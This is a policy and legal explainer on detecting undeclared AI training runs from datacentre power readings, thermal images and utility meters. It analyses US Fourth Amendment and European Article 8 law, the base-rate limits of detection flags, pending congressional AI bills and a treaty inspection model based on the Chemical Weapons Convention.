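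A regulator is unlikely to be able to put a probe on every chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied what a single meter for a whole facility could show. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all pause about once a second to exchange results. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle, whereas inference has no such shared rhythm.

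In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs within five minutes if the operator wasn't hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An operator can blur the rhythm of its power use by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most effective version of this hid 13% of runs for a whole day, but in a small experiment it took 93% more computing to train a model equally well. All the power data was simulated, so these figures may not hold in a real data centre.

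Other researchers want to find undeclared computers. A developer can split a training run among many small sites that periodically exchange results. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates whether the American grid would reveal such sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the most that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. It would stand out if it had its own meter, because few businesses use that much electricity so steadily. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an almost flat load.

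The developer could instead hide the chips behind a larger customer's meter. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts, and Parshall estimates that in many scenarios they would make about as many visits as federal workplace safety inspectors do now, roughly 30,000 a year.

Parshall cites Sacramento's search for heavy users as evidence that utilities can already find loads much smaller than a data centre's. The example is a reasonable engineering precedent, but a poor legal one because a judge had ruled a year earlier that the utility's screening broke state law. Parshall leaves most legal questions aside, but notes that commercial customers have less Fourth Amendment protection than households and that administrative warrants are available. Both points are correct, but neither would have made a programme lawful if it violated a statute.

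*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law review note on making cloud companies report on their customers, is the closest legal analysis. Lu expects courts not to protect usage figures, such as how much computing a customer bought, because cloud companies keep them as ordinary business records. Encrypted content, such as training data, would probably keep its protection. A detailed power recording falls between these categories because it is a by-product of running the machines, like a usage figure, but an analyst can use it to learn what kind of work the customer is doing.

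### A 100-megawatt data centre under American law

Suppose Congress requires operators to declare any training run that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a regulator wants to check a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100 chips draw about 32 megawatts with cooling and could perform 10²⁷ calculations in two years. On those figures, the site could power about 62,500 H100s and finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in roughly 24 days, or sooner with newer chips.

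An annual energy report would almost certainly miss the run. The run would use about 58 gigawatt-hours, less than 7% of the 876 that the site could use in a year, and the operator could use a similar amount for inference. Kimpson and colleagues, citing *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), note that total energy use only weakly limits how much computing an operator could do if it is trying to cheat.

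Under *Morton Salt*, the regulator could demand the report without a warrant if Congress had authorised it to. It is less clear whether the regulator could use figures that another agency already holds, and it probably could not use the answers to EIA's survey.

The utility's 15-minute readings would show when the site was busy. But each reading averages about 900 training cycles, so the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for disappears. The training run might appear as several weeks of steady load, with sudden drops whenever it stopped. A company processing a large archive of documents could produce a similar pattern. Parshall's test for steady loads wouldn't help either, since many data centres run day and night for legitimate reasons.

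If the regulator subpoenaed these readings from the utility, a federal court would probably find that the regulator had not searched the operator, because the older cases on business records are still good law. The main uncertainty is whether a court would extend *Chatrie* to a corporation's electricity use. State law could be a bigger obstacle. California's statute may protect data centres too, and a public utility there might then need evidence about this particular operator before it could answer an investigative request.

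Half-second readings would be much more useful, but the law on them is much less settled. If officials fixed a meter to equipment inside the building, they would probably be conducting a search. The Supreme Court held in *Jones* that attaching a GPS tracker to a car was a search because it intruded on the owner's property. The regulator would need the operator's consent, a warrant, or a statute with safeguards strong enough to replace a warrant.

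The warrants in *Barlow's* were for inspectors who visit and then leave, and it is uncertain how far such warrants could authorise a device that stays for years. Maine's requirement that lobster boats carry GPS trackers, which report their position around the clock, has led to a dispute over a similar question. Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026) filed a brief in April supporting a request for the Supreme Court to decide whether this tracking is an unreasonable search. A ruling for Maine would help an AI regulator, though commercial fishing has a much longer history of regulation than AI.

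Congress could instead order the operator to take the readings and report them. Lu warns that a company may become the government's agent if it monitors its customers only because a law requires it to. The Fourth Amendment would then apply to the company's monitoring. The risk is smaller if the company has its own reason to collect the data. Data centre operators have one, because the power swings from training are large enough to cause engineering problems. An order to keep and report existing measurements would therefore be safer than an order to start analysing what each customer is doing.

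The hardest case is a fast meter that the utility attaches to the supply cable outside the fence at the regulator's request. Nobody enters the property, and the regulator could compare the meter to the pen register in *Smith v. Maryland*, which recorded numbers as they left a caller's home. The operator would answer that the meter is meant to reveal what happens inside a covered building, where the Court in *Dow* said a company plainly expects privacy. Either side could win, so a careful regulator would get an administrative warrant.

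Thermal images are easy to take from outside but reveal little about the workload. They would show whether the cooling equipment was running hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests they might help confirm that an operator has switched its chips off. Pipes, water and fans smooth out changes in heat, so the once-a-second rhythm would almost certainly be lost before it reached the roof. Under *Dow*, taking such images is probably not a search, and an agency's general power to investigate should be enough to authorise it, unless the device could show details inside the building.

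### The same data centre in Europe

The GDPR would be of little help to the operator, because data about a company alone is not personal data. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is more useful, because in *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002) the European Court of Human Rights extended its protection of the "home" to a company's headquarters, branches and other business premises.

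Three road construction companies complained about a 1985 competition investigation in which French officials entered their premises and seized documents. The officials had wide powers to decide when and how extensively to inspect, and did not need a judge's approval. The court was prepared to assume that a state may interfere more freely with business premises than with homes, but it still found a violation because the safeguards were inadequate. The result resembles *Barlow's*, although the Strasbourg court examined the safeguards as a whole and did not devise a special kind of warrant.

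*Colas Est* involved officials who entered buildings. It does not decide whether a government interferes with a company's premises when it reads a meter or photographs a roof. The answer probably depends on how much the measurement reveals:

| Source | Could it be personal data? | Would Article 8 protect the company? | What would justify using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual energy report | Very unlikely | Weak claim | A clear reporting law |
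| 15-minute utility readings | Unlikely for a large site | Uncertain | A law allowing access for this purpose |
| Half-second readings from inside | Yes, if someone can link them to a tenant or employee | Strong claim if officials enter or install equipment | A specific law, limits on use and independent review |
| Thermal images from outside | Only if a person is identifiable | Weak claim for ordinary images | A clear power to investigate |

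An EU regulator couldn't simply reuse the confidential annual figures that data centres already report for energy efficiency. A law on AI training would have to create an exception or require a separate report.

Tenants are the most likely source of personal data. If a self-employed researcher rents a group of servers, readings for those servers relate to an identifiable person's work. Employees may be identifiable too, since someone could compare the time a job started with the staff rota and work out which engineer was on duty. A meter for the whole site would rarely reveal this, because it combines the power use of thousands of machines.

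The GDPR would probably still apply to the readings if tenants' names were replaced with codes but the regulator, like the Spanish grid operator, had a lawful way to identify people. The regulator would do better to collect readings for the whole site and ask about individual tenants only after finding a specific reason.

Even then, the state would have to show that it needed such detailed readings. If a half-second meter could send a warning without storing its readings, a court might ask why the regulator wanted to keep months of data. The Swiss water meter ruling's reasoning about surplus data would be persuasive, although the ruling does not bind EU courts.

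### What a flag is worth

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 data centres, and five are training models that they should have declared. The test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, it flags 4.5 violators and 49.75 innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site is a violator is:

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.75) ≈ 8.3%

A test that sounds very accurate is therefore wrong about 11 of every 12 sites it flags. Violators are so rare that even a small error rate among the innocent produces more flags than the violators do. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal:

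| False-alarm rate | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 49.75 | 8% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 9.95 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.995 | 82% |

Kimpson and colleagues report a 1% error rate for each five-minute recording. A day contains 288 of these recordings, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms every day. Their lowest error rate, roughly 0.1%, comes from combining a whole day's recordings into one decision.

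That lower rate covers only random errors in a simulated data centre. A site that processes documents in regular batches may have a power-use rhythm like that of training, and watching it for longer would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. Hardware can also cause misleading signals. In tests, one chip's power-management system produced a regular cycle of its own.

If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, a second flag would raise the chance of a violation from 8% to about 62%. But thermal images and power readings largely measure the same thing, because the electricity becomes heat. Chip delivery records or an employee's report would add more information.

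The flag suggests that a site is training something, but it doesn't show whether the run is large enough that the law requires the operator to declare it, or whether the operator has already done so. Estimating the run's size would require more information about the chips and how efficiently they were working.

An 8% chance is too low for a criminal search warrant. The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage, but few judges would accept evidence that is wrong more than nine times in ten. Cutting off a site's power or publicly accusing its operator on that evidence would be even worse. In Sacramento, deputies accused a disabled man of growing cannabis because of a high electricity reading, though he had never grown it.

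The flag can still justify a modest next step. The regulator could ask all 54 or so flagged operators to explain their readings, then subpoena job records from those with unconvincing answers.

A regulator could also use the flag to help decide which sites to inspect. Under the neutral plan that *Barlow's* requires, it could set out in advance that it will visit flagged sites more often and choose some unflagged sites at random. An operator might argue that a secret algorithm isn't a neutral criterion. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that operators already know its method and threshold, so a regulator using that method could disclose the algorithm.

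According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-site inspection is already practical but takes too much labour to provide continuous monitoring. Even a weak flag is therefore useful, as long as the regulator uses it to set priorities.

### Consent or contract

The simplest lawful route is for the operator to agree to monitoring. A government could write this into a contract to buy computing, or offer faster permits to companies that install an approved meter. If the operator consents freely, officials do not need a warrant for what the agreement covers.

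Consent works best for companies that want to prove they are following the rules. A developer planning a secret training run would refuse, or agree to monitoring at one site and train the model at another. A consent agreement would need to state how often the meter takes readings and who can see them, because permission to check monthly energy use does not cover a search for training runs.

An operator may not be able to consent for its tenants. Lu found that American courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service gives up Fourth Amendment rights. The large cloud companies' terms say that customers control their own data, and do not say that the company will monitor the content of that data for the police. A regulator relying on consent would be wise to ask for a consent clause that is very clear to tenants.

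A company that depends on federal contracts may also feel that it has to waive its constitutional rights. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter prohibits the government from requiring people to waive those rights for the treaty's purposes as a condition of a contract or benefit. This rule does not apply to AI, but Congress could pass a similar one that does.

### A statute with independent review

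A statute can bind operators who would never agree. For the 100-megawatt site, it could require the operator to declare large training runs, keep power and job records for a fixed period, and hand over specified records on demand. It would have to provide the precompliance review that *Patel* requires, and inspectors would need a warrant based on a published selection plan. The statute should limit use of the readings to checking declarations, since the regulator might otherwise build up a detailed record of a company's research.

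Lu thinks the First Amendment probably allows Congress to require companies to report plain facts, such as when a training run took place and how much computing it used. An order to judge whether a customer's model could help someone launch cyberattacks would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would force the company to express an uncertain opinion. A rule based on the number of calculations avoids this problem.

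*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that free speech and administrative law could also limit a system of AI licences. Those objections have less force against a narrow duty to declare training runs, but they matter more if a power reading can lead the government to block a model.

Congress has no such statute yet. On 4 December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, described three serious proposals:

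| Proposal | Main sponsor or sponsors | How it would check AI models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verifiers, with approval required before release | Proposed, not law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verifiers, without binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |

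All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any of them requiring power monitoring.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a need for a power meter. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Computing is one of the main inputs, so officials would want to check that companies were staying within the limits. But evaluators working inside a company might ask for its job records, which would contain more information than power readings. The meter would mainly help them check whether those records were complete.

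Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

A licensing system would not automatically allow inspections without a warrant. The Tenth Circuit (2024) considered a Kansas law under which the state licenses and inspects animal businesses, and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. Congress would avoid years of similar argument by providing for warrants from the start.

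### A treaty

A treaty may be necessary because a country that limits its own AI developers will want to know that others are doing the same, but it would not exempt inspectors in the United States from the Fourth Amendment. The best American model for applying the Amendment to treaty inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The convention bans chemical weapons and allows international inspections of chemical plants, including private ones. The Act sets out what happens when a plant's owner refuses an inspection.

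The government must first ask for consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". What it needs next depends on the type of inspection:

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the visit | Checking a plant that must report its activities | Another country suspects a violation |
| If the owner refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal search warrant |
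| What the judge needs to see | The plant is covered and inspectors chose it under the treaty's procedures | Probable cause, including the other country's evidence or reasons |

The judge must promptly issue a warrant for a routine inspection if the government shows that it has met the Act's conditions, which include time limits and a list of what inspectors want to examine. For some plants, the treaty's inspectorate must choose sites randomly, giving weight to geography and to what it knows about the declared sites. The Act also limits routine inspections of many plants to one a year.

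Under an AI treaty on this model, inspectors could visit the declared 100-megawatt data centre without any evidence from its power use. A flag could affect how often the inspectorate selected it, much as information about chemical plants does now. If another country demanded a challenge inspection based only on the flag, an 8% chance of a violation would not be enough for a criminal warrant. That country would need to add other evidence, such as an engineer's testimony.

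Hidden sites are harder to fit into this system. The Act's routine inspections cover plants that have to report under the treaty, while Parshall's small groups of chips might be in a factory or office that has declared no AI computing. Congress would have to pass a law subjecting such buildings to inspection, perhaps based on their electricity use. Parshall also estimates roughly 30,000 visits, while the Act allows at most 20 routine inspections a year nationwide for its less dangerous categories of chemical plant.

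Inspectors at chemical plants generally can't examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the treaty requires it. An AI treaty would have to deal with research data explicitly, because the records that best show what a training run was doing may also contain the developer's most valuable secrets. The Act bars inspectors from sending chemical samples to foreign laboratories. Negotiators could similarly require inspectors to analyse power recordings on site, so that nobody could copy the files and search them for secrets later.

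The President can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Governments would be tempted to use this exception for AI, since they may regard their leading developers as strategic assets. If several countries used it freely, the treaty would leave out the data centres that most worried the other countries.

American constitutional limits would matter much less for sites abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. US agencies could therefore probably take thermal images of a foreign company's data centre overseas without a warrant. US citizens have more protection abroad, but a federal appeals court held in 2008 that searches of them there need only be reasonable and do not require a warrant. The host country's law would still apply.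 If a European government collected a data centre's readings and passed them to the US government, the operator could challenge the European government under Article 8.
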